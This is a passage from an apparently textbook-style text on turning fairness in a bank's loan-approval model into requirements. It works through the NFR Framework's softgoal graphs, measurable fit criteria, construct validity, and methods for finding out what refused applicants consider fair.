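Whoever makes that decision will have to explain it later, perhaps to a regulator, a new manager or an applicant from group B. Requirements engineers can track such decisions with the NFR (non-functional requirement) Framework. John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon published it in 1992 for qualities that people can't define precisely when a project starts, such as security and performance.

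### Softgoals, links and labels

The framework treats each quality as a softgoal, a goal with no clear-cut test of whether a system achieves it. A softgoal is satisficed when the evidence that the system meets it well enough outweighs the evidence against, and denied when the evidence against is stronger. The word "satisfice" comes from Herbert Simon, who used it for solutions that are good enough without being the best possible.

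Engineers draw the softgoals as clouds and connect them with lines. *The NFR Framework in Action*, a chapter of a 2000 book on the method, builds such a graph for a credit card system. The steps come in roughly this order, though engineers often go back:

1. State the main qualities as softgoals, such as "secure accounts".
2. Refine each one into narrower subgoals. Secure accounts need integrity, confidentiality and availability. The link is an AND if the parent needs all its subgoals, and an OR if any one is enough.
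3. Look for operationalisations, which are designs that somebody could build. Nobody can build "good response time", but a programmer can add an index to a database.
4. Link each design to every softgoal it affects, including those it harms. Asking customers for extra identification helps confidentiality but makes the system less friendly to use, a softgoal that was not in the graph until then.
5. Attach claims, which are written arguments for a priority or a choice, such as "Accuracy is vital".
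6. Choose designs, and work out what the choice means for the softgoals at the top.

The links in step 4 differ in strength. Horkoff and Yu (2009), in *Evaluating Goal Achievement in Enterprise Modeling*, distinguish four main types. A *make* link represents positive evidence that is enough to satisfice the softgoal, and a *help* link represents positive evidence that is not enough. *Break* and *hurt* are their respective negative counterparts.

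Step 6, the labelling procedure, starts at the bottom of the graph. A chosen design labels the softgoal above it "satisficed" through a make link, "partly satisficed" through help, "partly denied" through hurt and "denied" through break. A parent takes the lowest label among its subgoals if its link is AND and the highest if it is OR.

A softgoal may receive several labels at once. Horkoff and Yu's rules settle the easy cases, such as when the labels are all positive or all negative and at least one is full. The engineer has to judge the rest, including any mixture of positive and negative labels and any set of partial labels that may or may not add up to a full one. The engineer can also answer "conflict", which means the evidence on each side is about equally strong.

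In the credit card example, two chosen designs improve response time, and a third, which checks each request against eligibility rules, makes it worse. The engineer labels response time satisficed because of a claim that optimised checking "will not hurt response time much". Nobody has measured response time at this stage, but anyone can once the system is running.

### A graph for the loan model

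An analyst might split the top softgoal, "fair lending decisions", with an AND link into "like applicants treated alike" and "balanced outcomes across groups". By using the AND link, the analyst has already taken a position on a contested question. Someone who thinks fairness is only about merit would leave out the balance subgoal and get different labels from then on.

Suppose the bank is considering three designs. It could remove the protected attribute (here, the applicant's group) from the model's inputs, set a different approval threshold for each group, or have loan officers review every refusal. For now, "balanced" means equal approval rates, and applicants are "alike" if the model gives them the same score.

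| Design | Like applicants treated alike | Balanced outcomes across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the protected attribute | Help | Hurt |
| Group-specific thresholds | Break | Make |
| Human review of refusals | Help | Help |

Each of these links needs a supporting claim. Removing the attribute helps but isn't enough, because other inputs can still reveal it. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank in which one program lawfully uses nationality and place of birth to estimate the risk of money laundering, and passes its score to another program that sets credit limits. Nationality would still influence the limits even if it were deleted from the second program's inputs. The design can also hurt balance. In the earlier example of women's shorter employment records, a short record may be a weaker warning sign for a woman than for a man, and a model without information on sex cannot learn this.

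With group-specific thresholds, the bank can lower the threshold for group B until it approves 800 of that group's 1,000 applicants, the same as in group A. But two people with the same score may then get different decisions.

Human review lets an officer notice when a refusal is based on an error in the file. It also improves balance slightly, because group B has 400 refusals and group A has 200. If officers overturn one refusal in ten in each group, approval rates rise to 82% for group A and 64% for group B.

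The labelling gives these results:

| Chosen designs | Like applicants treated alike | Balanced outcomes across groups | Fair lending decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | Partly satisficed | Partly denied | Partly denied |
| Group-specific thresholds | Denied | Satisficed | Denied |
| Human review | Partly satisficed | Partly satisficed | Partly satisficed |
| All three | Mixed labels, needs a judgment | Mixed labels, needs a judgment | Depends on both judgments |

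The bank could choose all three, since it could keep group membership out of the score and use it only when applying the thresholds. The mixed labels show the conflict. Only the thresholds fully achieve balance, and they do so by treating people with the same score differently. If the engineer labels either subgoal "conflict", the AND link prevents the top softgoal from getting a better label. Fairness criteria that provably exclude each other get the same label as conflicts that a better design would remove.

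Human review gets the best label for the top goal, but it only narrows the gap in approval rates from 20 percentage points to 18. A help link does not record the size of an effect, so a design that halved the gap could get the same label.

The result also depends on how the engineer treats the designs that the bank did not choose. The table leaves them unlabelled, but the framework also allows an engineer to label them as denied, which makes them count as evidence too. Rejecting the thresholds would then count fully against balanced outcomes, because a make link connects the two, and human review would no longer get a clear result. Supakkul's *Label Propagation* documents a toolkit that offers a similar choice. An engineer can switch between "closed-world" and "open-world" assumptions, and the program then re-evaluates every label in the diagram.

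The meaning of "balanced" matters even more. If it means equal opportunity, the loan model is already balanced, and lowering the threshold for group B would upset that balance. The make link would then become a negative one, but nothing else in the drawing would need to change.

### Recorded reasons and catalogues

According to *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, most companies that deal with fairness rely on informal practices such as checklists and team discussions. A softgoal graph improves on these by recording which designs were rejected and why.

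*Using Non-Functional Requirements to Systematically Support Change* (Chung, Nixon and Yu, 1995) uses a loan system based on the policies of Barclays Bank to show why this is useful. When the bank changes its base rate, the new rate applies to all borrowers immediately. Engineers could store the rate in one central place, copy it into every client's record, or do both. They chose central storage because it was the fastest to update, and rejected the combination because of its overhead. Then the bank wanted statements that listed past rates. Central storage now meant an extra look-up for each client, and copying could leave an outdated rate on a statement. The combination, which was still in the graph with the reason for its rejection, became the best choice. Chung and colleagues worked from two editions of the bank's published code of practice, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't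 show that it saved anyone time.

Engineers can also reuse parts of a graph. The framework includes catalogues of qualities, methods for achieving them, and known side effects. A side-effect catalogue for lending might list credit losses under group-specific thresholds. Raising group B's approval rate to 80% means approving 200 more people, of whom at most 60 would repay. An engineer who consulted the catalogue would add "low credit losses" to the graph before the risk department objected.

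Ramadan and colleagues want to build a machine-readable network of threats to fairness and controls against them. The idea comes from security, where researchers built a network that updates a system's security requirements when someone discovers a weakness in an encryption method. An entry about such a weakness is easy to reuse because it applies to every bank that uses the method. A fairness entry such as "group-specific thresholds break equal treatment", however, is true only where people consider two applicants with the same score alike, so a fairness catalogue would need to include with each entry the definition it depends on.

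### Replacing softgoals with measurable qualities

Li, Horkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Non-functional Requirements as Qualities, with a Spice of Ontology*, object to the idea that quality requirements are softgoals. They argue that most requirements are soft when stakeholders first state them. For example, the functional requirement "Upon request, the system shall schedule a meeting" is vague until someone decides whether the meeting can be on a weekend. Softgoals are therefore useful early in a project, but nobody can test a finished system against a goal that still has no criterion.

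In their notation, a requirement names a quality, the thing that has it, and the region where the quality's value must lie. They turn "search results in an acceptable time" into "processing time (file search): ≤ 8 sec." The loan model's subgoal about balance could become "approval-rate gap (loan decisions): ≤ 5 percentage points", which anyone with the bank's records can test. Requirements engineers call this kind of measurable test a fit criterion.

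Three operators make strict requirements more realistic. Universality sets the share of cases in which the requirement must hold, for example 95% of months. Gradability allows a value to be near the region but outside it. Agreement sets the share of observers who must agree that the system meets the requirement. Li and colleagues intend it for subjective qualities, such as an appealing interface.

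Agreement looks like a suitable measure of fairness, but an overall percentage can hide who disagrees. Suppose a bank requires 80% of its customers to find its decisions fair, and asks 800 people from group A and 200 from group B. The bank meets the requirement even if everyone in group A says yes and everyone in group B says no. To prevent this, it would have to set a percentage for each group.

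Their advice on choosing numbers also works less well for fairness. To decide what counts as "easy" to learn, they suggest measuring similar products and using, say, the average. If other lenders all had a gap of 20 points between the groups, a bank that followed this advice would accept the same gap.

Li and colleagues tried their approach on 370 quality requirements from 15 software projects, which they split into 481 statements. They judged 143 of these to be vague and 86 impossible to satisfy in practice, usually because of words like "all". For one project, a meeting scheduler, they rewrote all 58 quality goals in their notation, which shows that it is expressive enough for ordinary requirements. But they worked from archived text, so they couldn't ask stakeholders whether the new versions matched what the stakeholders had wanted.

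An engineer who writes the loan requirement in this way must choose explicitly between the gap in approval rates and the gap among creditworthy applicants. The notation doesn't help with that choice, so the engineer still needs somewhere to record the arguments for and against each measure, such as a softgoal graph. Li and colleagues call contribution links indispensable but left combining them with their notation for later.

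### Fairness requirements that change at run time

A criterion that stakeholders accept today may not suit them next year. Farahani, Pasquale and colleagues (2021), in *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems*, want software to adjust to such changes while it is running. Their example is an online supermarket that starts with the requirement that all shoppers have equal access to items. During a pandemic, three more requirements follow:

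- Elderly shoppers have priority from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. on working days.
- Nobody may buy more than 20 items per trip.
- The shop must sell health-related items without any restriction. The government adds this one.

Farahani and colleagues put these requirements into a goal model and refine each into a stakeholder, a policy and the resources the policy uses. A policy consists of rules and actions. For the priority period, the rule picks out shoppers under 65 between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. The action either removes the item from the shopper's basket or sends the shopper out of the online shop.

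The software then repeatedly monitors the resources, analyses which requirements are unmet, plans a response and carries it out. To find conflicts, it looks for requirements that use the same resource or affect the same people. Removing an item changes the order, a resource that the rule on health-related items also uses, so Farahani and colleagues prefer to send the shopper out as the safest option. But if the shop turns away a 40-year-old at 11 a.m., that person cannot buy medicine there either. The software misses this conflict if it compares only resources, but comparing the people affected at least flags the two requirements as likely to clash.

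The paper presents the approach as an idea, without a working system, and warns that the number of possible influences between requirements grows quickly. It also assumes that someone has already elicited the requirements precisely and refined them into rules.

Ramadan and colleagues are only partly right to complain that the requirements this method produces may be subjective and uncertain because they remain at the level of goals. Any tester can check whether the shop gives priority to people aged 65 or over between two stated times, but the step from "prioritise protected groups" to that rule is subjective. The model includes no reason for setting the age at 65 rather than 70, or for giving no priority to a younger shopper with a disability.

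### Whose judgment a label records

In the NFR Framework, the developer decides which softgoals to state and how to refine them, and can override any label or change any link at any time. This discretion does little harm when the softgoal is response time, since users will soon notice a slow system. A wrong label on a fairness softgoal can stay in place much longer because applicants rarely see how the bank treats anyone else.

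Suppose the bank chooses all three designs for its loan model, and the engineer has to label the softgoal "like applicants treated alike". The engineer may label it partly satisficed, believing that group B's records understate its members' reliability and that people with the same score are therefore not really alike. A rejected applicant from group A who scored higher than an approved applicant from group B would label it denied. The graph has room for only one label, so unless the engineer records the objection as a claim, a later reader will see "partly satisficed" without knowing that anyone disagreed.

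Automating the procedure still leaves this judgment to people. Giorgini, Mylopoulos and colleagues developed algorithms that carry labels through a goal model without human help, even when some goals are inconsistent. *An Approach for Evaluating Softgoals Using Weight* proposes weights to help engineers resolve conflicts. Somebody has to decide how strong each link is or how much each softgoal should weigh, and any disagreement about that decision is even harder to see in a number than in a label.

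A better remedy is to give each stakeholder separate softgoals. Horkoff and Yu do this with i*, a modelling language related to the NFR Framework. They studied a charity that counsels young people by phone and was considering doing so online. In their simplified model, the organisation wants to avoid scandal, the counsellors want to avoid burnout and the young people want anonymity. Each of these softgoals has its own label. A bank could likewise draw "fair lending decisions" once for itself and once for the applicants in each group, and accept that the labels may differ.

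Even then, the labels may come from someone other than the stakeholder. The full study covered 63 kinds of people and organisations and 405 possible dependencies between them. The stakeholders were mostly unfamiliar with modelling and had little time for it, so the analysts built the models themselves from interviews and site visits. If a bank's analysts do the same, they should record next to each label who made the judgment and whether they asked the people whose views it is supposed to represent.

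## Turning fairness into a measurable requirement

A softgoal label records what an engineer believed about a design, but an auditor deciding whether the finished loan model is acceptable needs a test that doesn't depend on that belief. Requirements engineers use a fit criterion for this. *Atomic Requirements* (Robertson and Robertson, 2009) defines a fit criterion as a measurement that lets people test "non-subjectively" whether a solution fits the original requirement.

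### Fit criteria, scales and scenarios

Suzanne and James Robertson use fit criteria in Volere, their method for finding and writing requirements. *Fit Criteria and Rationale*, a chapter of their textbook, gives the example of a requirement for rope "of a suitable size". Nobody can test whether the delivered rope meets that requirement, but anyone with a ruler could if it specified a diameter of 2 centimetres and a length of 2 metres.

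In Volere, each requirement gets a card with its fit criterion, a one-sentence description, a rationale, the name of the person who raised the requirement, and a list of other requirements that it would rule out. The rationale matters because a fit criterion can be precise and still be wrong. In one of the Robertsons' examples, library software has to identify a borrower's outstanding books because librarians need to know which loans are overdue before they extend one. The fit criterion counts a book as outstanding if its loan expires today or earlier. Anyone can test that, but a librarian who compares it with the rationale might object that a book due back today isn't overdue yet.

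The consultant Tom Gilb breaks a measurable requirement into more parts. Gilb (2005), in *How to Quantify Quality*, describes these among others:

- The scale defines what to measure, and in what units.
- The meter is a practical way of measuring it.
- Benchmarks, such as "Past", show where things stand now.
- "Fail" marks a level that counts as failure, and "Goal" marks the level to reach.
- Qualifiers specify the people, places and times to which each level applies.

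In an example from the magazine Methods & Tools, a task took users 65 minutes. The developers set 35 minutes as tolerable and 25 as the goal. They expected one design change to save 20 minutes, but it saved 38. The task then took 27 minutes, which was tolerable but two minutes over the goal.

Gilb holds that people can express every quality quantitatively, even before they have a way to measure it. A bank could therefore agree on a limit for the gap between two groups before it has the repayment data to calculate the gap. He also warns: "Don't choose the easy Scale, choose the powerful Scale." He calls a scale powerful if it gives direct control over what stakeholders need. In lending, the easy scale is demographic parity, because the bank needs only its own decisions and each applicant's group. Measuring equal opportunity also requires finding out who would repay. A bank could adopt demographic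 parity because it is easier to calculate, without anyone having argued that it is the right notion of fairness.

Software architects often write a quality requirement as a scenario with six parts. For the loan model, a scenario might look like this:

| Part | Loan example |
|---|---|
| Source of the stimulus | People who want a personal loan |
| Stimulus | They submit 2,000 complete applications |
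| Environment | Normal operation, over one quarter |
| Artifact | The model, and the loan officers who review its refusals |
| Response | The bank approves or refuses each application |
| Response measure | Approval rates for creditworthy applicants in groups A and B differ by at most five percentage points |

The stimulus in such a scenario can be a single event, such as a server crash. But one loan application can't show whether two groups have equal approval rates, so here the stimulus has to be a whole quarter's applications. An engineer could also change the environment by writing a second scenario for a recession, when the bank approves far fewer people and a five-point gap means something different.

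### What usability and security engineers did

"Easy to use" was once about as vague as "fair". ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". An engineer who wants an easy loan application form therefore has to name the users, their goal and the setting. The engineer might then require that at least 90% of first-time applicants using a phone submit a complete application within 20 minutes without help. This task success rate with a time limit covers effectiveness and part of efficiency, but the engineer would need another measure for satisfaction.

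According to ISO, usability is an outcome of using a product, not an attribute of the product. Ramadan and colleagues quote a similar remark that fairness is "a property of the software composed into its system". If loan officers overturn the model's refusals mainly for group A, the bank's lending can be unfair even when the model's own decisions satisfy the criterion.

Measuring usability thoroughly is expensive. Glinz (2008), in *A Risk-Based, Value-Oriented Approach to Quality Requirements*, counts 28 directly measurable aspects of usability in the international quality standard of the time. Even these would not include an obvious measure for an order-tracking website, the share of tracking attempts that fail or that users abandon. Engineers can save money by measuring only a few aspects, but the system may then fail completely on the rest and end up worse than if they had set no numerical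 targets. Fairness carries the same risk. A bank that specifies only approval rates could close the gap in those rates by offering group B smaller loans at higher interest.

Glinz therefore rejects the rule that engineers should quantify every quality requirement. A contract for a new car doesn't specify four tyres, because the buyer and dealer already share that understanding. Quantification is more justified when a shared understanding is missing and a failure would do serious harm, as with fairness in lending. However, Glinz also weighs a requirement by the importance of the stakeholder who states it, on a scale from minor to critical. A bank that rates refused applicants as minor stakeholders would conclude that their requirement needs little precision.

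A 2003 technical note from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) turns a security goal ("Sensitive information must be made secure") into a company policy and then into a testable requirement. An engineer writes the requirement by filling in a template with details such as the data, the network, the kind of damage and the attacker's skill. One such requirement is that the application shall protect personal transmissions over public networks from corruption by one hour of unsophisticated attacks, at least 99.9% of the time. The hour of attacks is there only to make the requirement testable. The SEI warns that it may not match the attacks the system will face, which are hard or impossible to estimate. A fairness test on last year's applicants has a similar weakness if next year's applicants are different.

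In *Security Requirements Engineering*, Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008) begin with an asset and a harm, such as someone erasing a company's customer records and costing it revenue. They point out that people usually express security as bad things that must never happen, and that testers can hardly prove a negative. It helps to state instead what shall happen in a given situation. "The model shall never discriminate by sex" has the same problem. Testers can check a narrower requirement, "If a tester changes only the applicant's sex, the decision shall stay the same", though it covers only one form of discrimination.

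Haley and colleagues also want engineers to write down their trust assumptions, which are assumptions that particular parts of the world will behave as expected. In lending, engineers might assume that credit bureaus record missed payments with equal accuracy for both groups.

SEI's template needs two changes before a bank can use it for fairness. The first is to replace the attacker with a cause, such as a proxy, because most unfair lending has no attacker and results from the system's normal operation. The second, which is harder, is to add a place for rival definitions of the harm. The template has none because security engineers largely agree on what it means for someone to corrupt a transmission.

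### Rewriting the loan requirement

Taken literally, Ramadan and colleagues' vague requirement that "applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background" would stop the bank from considering income or debts at all, which no lender could accept. The engineer should first ask the person who raised it what they were worried about. Suppose the answer is that people in group B have lower incomes on average, and that the bank may be turning away those who would repay. The four elements could then be:

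1. People protected: everyone who submits a complete application for a personal loan.
2. Protected characteristic: membership of group A or group B.
3. Attributes whose use is justified: income, existing debts and repayment history.
4. Notion of fairness: equal opportunity.

This gives a better requirement: "Among applicants for personal loans who would repay, the system shall approve members of groups A and B at the same rate. It shall base its decisions only on income, existing debts and repayment history." The word "only" is an addition to the method of Ramadan and colleagues, who ask engineers to list the justified attributes. It is needed because a list of what the bank may use does not by itself forbid using anything else.

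The third and fourth elements can also conflict. Ramadan and colleagues count an attribute as justified even if its use leads to discrimination, and give the example of refusing to let blind people take a driving test. Suppose the model uses income and, as a result, approves 90% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 80% in group B. This result violates the fourth element but seems acceptable under the third, so the specification must state which takes precedence. Under the wording above, the bank may use income but must still achieve equal rates.

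The new version is still not testable. Two measured rates will almost never be exactly the same, and nobody has said how to establish who would repay. At least five more items are necessary:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Metric | The difference between the two groups' approval rates among creditworthy applicants, in percentage points |
| Threshold | Goal: at most 3 points. Fail: more than 5 points |
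| Population | All complete applications, online and in branches, including those that loan officers decide |
| Time window | Each calendar quarter. The bank checks repayment 12 months after each decision |
| Evidence | Repayment records for approved applicants, and for a random 5% of refused applicants to whom the bank lends anyway |

Each entry involves a choice that can change the verdict. If the bank approves 95% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 90% in group B, the difference is five points. The difference is the same at 10% and 5%, although a creditworthy applicant in group A is then twice as likely to get a loan. The ratio of approval rates distinguishes the two cases, but it makes the first look harmless (0.95), even though the bank refuses creditworthy applicants in group B twice as often as those in group A. In some settings the law affects the choice of threshold, but elsewhere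 the stakeholders have to agree on one.

The time window delays the answer by a year. The bank could shorten the wait by counting anyone who has paid on time for three months as creditworthy, but many borrowers default after that.

Collecting this evidence costs money. In the earlier example, the bank refuses 600 of its 2,000 applicants, so approving a random 5% of those refused means 30 extra loans. On average, 23 of these borrowers would not repay, which is bad for the bank and possibly for them. Of the seven who would repay, about four would come from group A and three from group B. That is far too few to estimate a gap, so the bank would have to combine data from many quarters or lend to more people. Glinz describes a similar problem with portability, the ease of moving software to a new platform. Measuring it directly would mean moving the system and also rebuilding it from scratch,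 so engineers measure something cheaper that they expect to vary with it. A bank that will not pay for the extra loans also needs a substitute, such as an estimate from the records of approved borrowers.

The loan model meets this requirement with a gap of zero. If a stakeholder concerned about past exclusion made demographic parity the fourth element and changed the metric to match, the requirement would be just as precise, but the same model would fail it.

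### A planned template and knowledge graph

Ramadan and colleagues intend to extend MASTER, an existing set of phrase templates, to help engineers write fairness requirements. Glinz defines a phrase template as a pattern for the structure of a sentence that expresses a single requirement. MASTER's templates combine fixed text with variable and optional parts. With the variable parts in capitals, an extended template might read: "The SYSTEM shall ensure NOTION OF FAIRNESS for PEOPLE PROTECTED with respect to PROTECTED CHARACTERISTIC, while allowing the use of JUSTIFIED ATTRIBUTES."

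A machine-readable glossary would supply the terms. The network of threats and controls would be two linked knowledge graphs, which record concepts and the relations between them. One graph would hold general knowledge about fairness, including constraints from the European Union's AI Act, and the other would cover a single field such as lending. An engineer would look up the threats to a planned system and use the matching controls to write its requirements.

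A second tool would compare designs with the finished requirements. In the paper's example, a loan system sends applicants with an income above 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another. If income is a proxy for age, the tool would report a risk. But income is also the most obvious attribute for a lender to justify using, so the engineer would need the third element to tell whether the reported risk is a defect.

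The design check follows data through the system but treats the learned model as a black box, so it could show that a proxy reaches the decision but not what share of creditworthy applicants the model approves. The paper also proposes automatically generated tests to confirm that protected attributes and their proxies do not influence decisions. Those tests would suit individual fairness better than equal opportunity, which concerns rates and needs a number that the four elements do not include.

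This plan has not been evaluated, and Ramadan and colleagues describe the idea that knowledge graphs can support fairness requirements as a hypothesis. A useful first test would be to give several engineers the vague loan requirement, only some of them with the template, and see whether those with it write more precise versions and whether applicants find those versions closer to what they need.

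### Whether the number measures fairness

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach took up that last problem in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), using methods from the social sciences. Social scientists often study constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. They infer a construct from things they can observe, such as income, and then have to show that the inference is sound. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the construct it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, which lead to the following questions about the loan criterion:

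| Aspect | Question about the five-point limit |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look plausible to people who know lending? |
| Content validity | Does it cover everything that fairness in lending includes? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other accepted measures of fair lending? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else, such as how hard each group is to predict? |
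| Predictive validity | Do banks that meet it do better on related outcomes, such as upheld complaints? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the results fit what people already know about unfair lending? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to applicants once the bank starts managing to this number? |

Usability engineers can answer most of the corresponding questions about a task success rate by watching people use the form. For fairness, content validity is the hardest kind to establish, because people disagree about what fairness includes. Convergent validity is not much easier, since the other accepted measures often give conflicting results. Jacobs and Wallach argue that some disputes that seem to be about how to measure fairness are really about what fairness is. The distinction is useful because a statistician can help settle whether a 12-month record is a good sign of repayment, but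 not whether fairness is about repayment at all.

The loan criterion also depends on a second construct, because "would repay" is an inference. Ramadan and colleagues cite a 2019 study of software that American hospitals used to predict which patients needed extra care. The software used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need, and so rated patients of African descent as less ill than equally sick patients of European descent.

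Something similar could happen at the bank. Suppose it counts borrowers as repaying only if they are never more than 30 days late, and many people in group B have irregular wages. The model refuses 340 people in group B whom the bank classes as bad risks, but suppose 60 of them would pay late but in full. If the bank's other classifications are correct, group B has 660 creditworthy applicants, not 600, and the model approves 540 of them, or 82%. The real gap between the groups is then eight points, which fails the requirement, although the bank's figures show no gap.

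A criterion can also miss unfairness when all the data are correct. Brun and Meliou imagine a system that selects people by height. Suppose that half of each group in the loan example is tall and that height is unrelated to repayment. The system approves the 500 tall people in group A and the 500 short people in group B. It therefore approves 50% of the creditworthy applicants in each group (400 of 800 in one and 300 of 600 in the other) and passes the rewritten requirement's test with a gap of zero.

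Comparing approval rates for combinations of protected characteristics would not reveal this, because height is not one of them. But a reviewer would notice that height is not a permitted attribute, unless the model inferred it from something else, and a tester who changed only the group on each application would see every decision reversed. A requirement that combines a numerical limit with a rule about individual cases is therefore harder for an unfair model to satisfy.

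### The formalism trap and the case for writing it down

A more basic objection, which adding more checks does not answer, is that fairness can be procedural, contextual and contestable in ways that mathematics cannot resolve. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues, uses the term "formalism trap" for the failure to account for the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness. The trap is one of several mistakes the paper describes computer scientists making when they isolate a technical problem from its social setting.

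Ramadan and colleagues use the term more narrowly than Selbst and colleagues. They warn that inexperienced developers may fall into the trap by leaving out the four elements or other aspects of a changing system, which makes the trap sound like incomplete specification. For Selbst and colleagues, a developer who completes every field is still in the trap if they believe the completed form has settled what fairness is.

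Group metrics do not measure the procedural part of fairness. If two banks make identical decisions about identical applicants, every group metric gives them the same score, even if one bank gives reasons for each refusal and lets people correct errors in their files while the other sends a one-line rejection. Engineers can cover procedure with ordinary functional requirements that are easy to test, for example that the bank shall explain each refusal within ten days and let the applicant appeal to a person who can reverse it. Context is harder to deal with, because a criterion that suits personal loans may not suit mortgages, though qualifiers like Gilb's at least require engineers to state where a criterion applies. Adding requirements does not make the choice of equal opportunity any less contestable.

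The reply to Selbst and colleagues is that the bank will apply some criterion whether or not anyone writes it down. A model's approval threshold already determines how many creditworthy people in each group it refuses. If the specification requires only fair treatment, a critic and the bank can both claim to be right. Glinz lists this among the problems with qualitative requirements, noting that developers and customers disagree about whether the system meets them and have no clear criterion for settling the disagreement. Once the five-point limit is in writing, an applicants' group can argue that five points is too many, that the repayment rule counts late payers as defaulters, or that the bank chose the wrong notion of fairness.

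This is a good argument for explicit criteria, but only if the people affected can read them, since an applicant cannot challenge a limit in an internal document. A number can also make complaints easier to dismiss. If an applicant complains about an error in their file, a manager can reply that the gap is only two points. Publishing the rationale with the number makes this harder, because people can then see which concern the number was meant to address and which it leaves out.

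Gilb's template for a scale has fields for its owner, known problems and limitations. In his example, a scale for how quickly staff can get a client started with an application, he enters "None recorded yet" for both problems and limitations. To fill in those two fields honestly for its lending criterion, a bank would have to record at least that the criterion may misclassify people who pay late, that it relies on a small number of test loans, and that some stakeholders wanted equal approval rates instead.

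## Finding out what affected people consider fair

Somebody has to ask stakeholders what they consider fair before a bank can record that some of them want equal approval rates. Requirements engineers developed most of their elicitation methods for clients and users, who are easy to find and have reasons to take part. A refused loan applicant is neither. She never sees the software and may not know that a model was used in the decision.

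### Whom to ask

Before engineers elicit requirements, they identify the stakeholders, meaning the people and organisations with an interest in the system. They usually start with the roles in the project, then look for everyone affected by the system's results, and ask each person who else they should talk to. For the loan model, the project roles are the risk department, the loan officers and the compliance staff. The results also affect the applicants. Some would have repaid a loan that the bank refused, while others got a loan they could not repay, which the fairness metrics count as a favourable decision. People who never applied because they expected a refusal are not in the bank's records, so engineers would have to reach them through debt advisers or community groups. Public bodies sometimes have a standing group to consult. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council when it planned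 a model for checking welfare applications.

A viewpoint is a description of the problem from one stakeholder's position. Engineers write the viewpoints separately so that they can see the differences before merging them. For example, the bank's risk department counts a loan that someone fails to repay as an error, while a refused applicant counts the refusal of someone who would have repaid. An engineer who started with a single description would probably have adopted the bank's meaning without noticing. Khatwani, Jin and colleagues (2017) repeated an earlier case study of this technique. They confirmed that it gives engineers a rich understanding of the problem, and found that software for drawing the models saves some of the considerable time the technique takes.

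A project short of time might ask an employee to imagine the applicants' viewpoint. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested how well people make such guesses in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. They first surveyed 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants. Participants read 36 descriptions of an AI program that would decide claims one to six weeks faster than a public servant but make 5% to 30% more false rejections. They rated their preference in each case from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). About half answered for themselves, and the rest as they thought the other group would, with claimants answering as non-claimants and vice versa.

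A second experiment, on the British benefit Universal Credit, had nearly equal numbers of claimants and non-claimants. Participants also earned a few pence for each guess within five points of the other group's average.

| | US, 987 people | UK, 1,462 people |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' willingness to let AI decide, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
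| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not significant) |

These errors are small on a 100-point scale, but the non-claimants erred in the direction that would suit an agency keen to automate. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that British non-claimants guessed better if they had received other benefits, knew claimants or expected to claim soon. A bank therefore can't assume that an employee who once struggled to get credit will accurately represent the views of the people it refuses.

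A general survey would not solve the problem either. In the American sample, the average answer was about one point away from the non-claimants' average and nearly five points away from the claimants'. In *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a Max Planck Society press release on the study, Dong calls it a "dangerous assumption" that average opinion represents everyone concerned.

The evidence that claimants understand the other group better is less consistent. In a third experiment, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Both groups misjudged how much the other cared about false rejections, but only the non-claimants misjudged how much the other cared about speed. None of the experiments covered fairness criteria or lending. Still, the results are a good reason for a bank to check its employees' guesses with applicants.

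### Interviews, scenarios and cases of discrimination

Asking applicants directly what fairness means may not reveal much. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people a similar question, and some struggled to answer it. A scenario gives people something definite to judge. For example, two applicants have the same income and debts, but one has a two-year gap in her employment record because she was caring for a child, and the model approves only the other. The interviewer asks whether the bank should have treated them alike, then changes a detail, such as the reason for the gap. The answers show which differences between applicants people consider relevant. Individual fairness requires this information because its distance measure quantifies how alike two applicants are.

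People tend to think a system fairer when it decides in their favour, so Luo and her co-authors did not tell participants whether the model would have approved them. A bank that interviews real applicants can't do this, since they already know the result. It should interview both approved and refused applicants, and record which group each opinion came from.

A use case lists the steps by which someone gets something useful from a system. Around 2000, Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl introduced the misuse case, which lists the steps by which someone uses the system to cause harm. Security engineers draw misuse cases in black beside the ordinary use cases, with arrows to show what each one threatens and which countermeasures would help. To adapt the technique to discrimination, an engineer has to replace the malicious actor, just as they would replace the attacker in SEI's template.

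| Part | Security | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A thief with a stolen password | A loan officer doing ordinary work |
| Steps | The thief logs in as a customer, takes out a loan and sends the money elsewhere | The officer enters an application, the model marks it down for a short employment record, and the officer confirms the refusal |
| Harm | The customer owes money she never received | Someone who would have repaid gets no loan |
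| Who would notice | The customer, on her next statement | Perhaps nobody, since applicants can't compare decisions |
| Countermeasure | A second proof of identity | The officer asks about short records before refusing |

Refused applicants can help write such cases without knowing statistics, because they only need to describe what happened to them. The countermeasure is usually a functional requirement that testers can check. But the bank can't tell from a single case how often the harm occurs or whether it affects one group more than another, so it still needs a criterion for rates.

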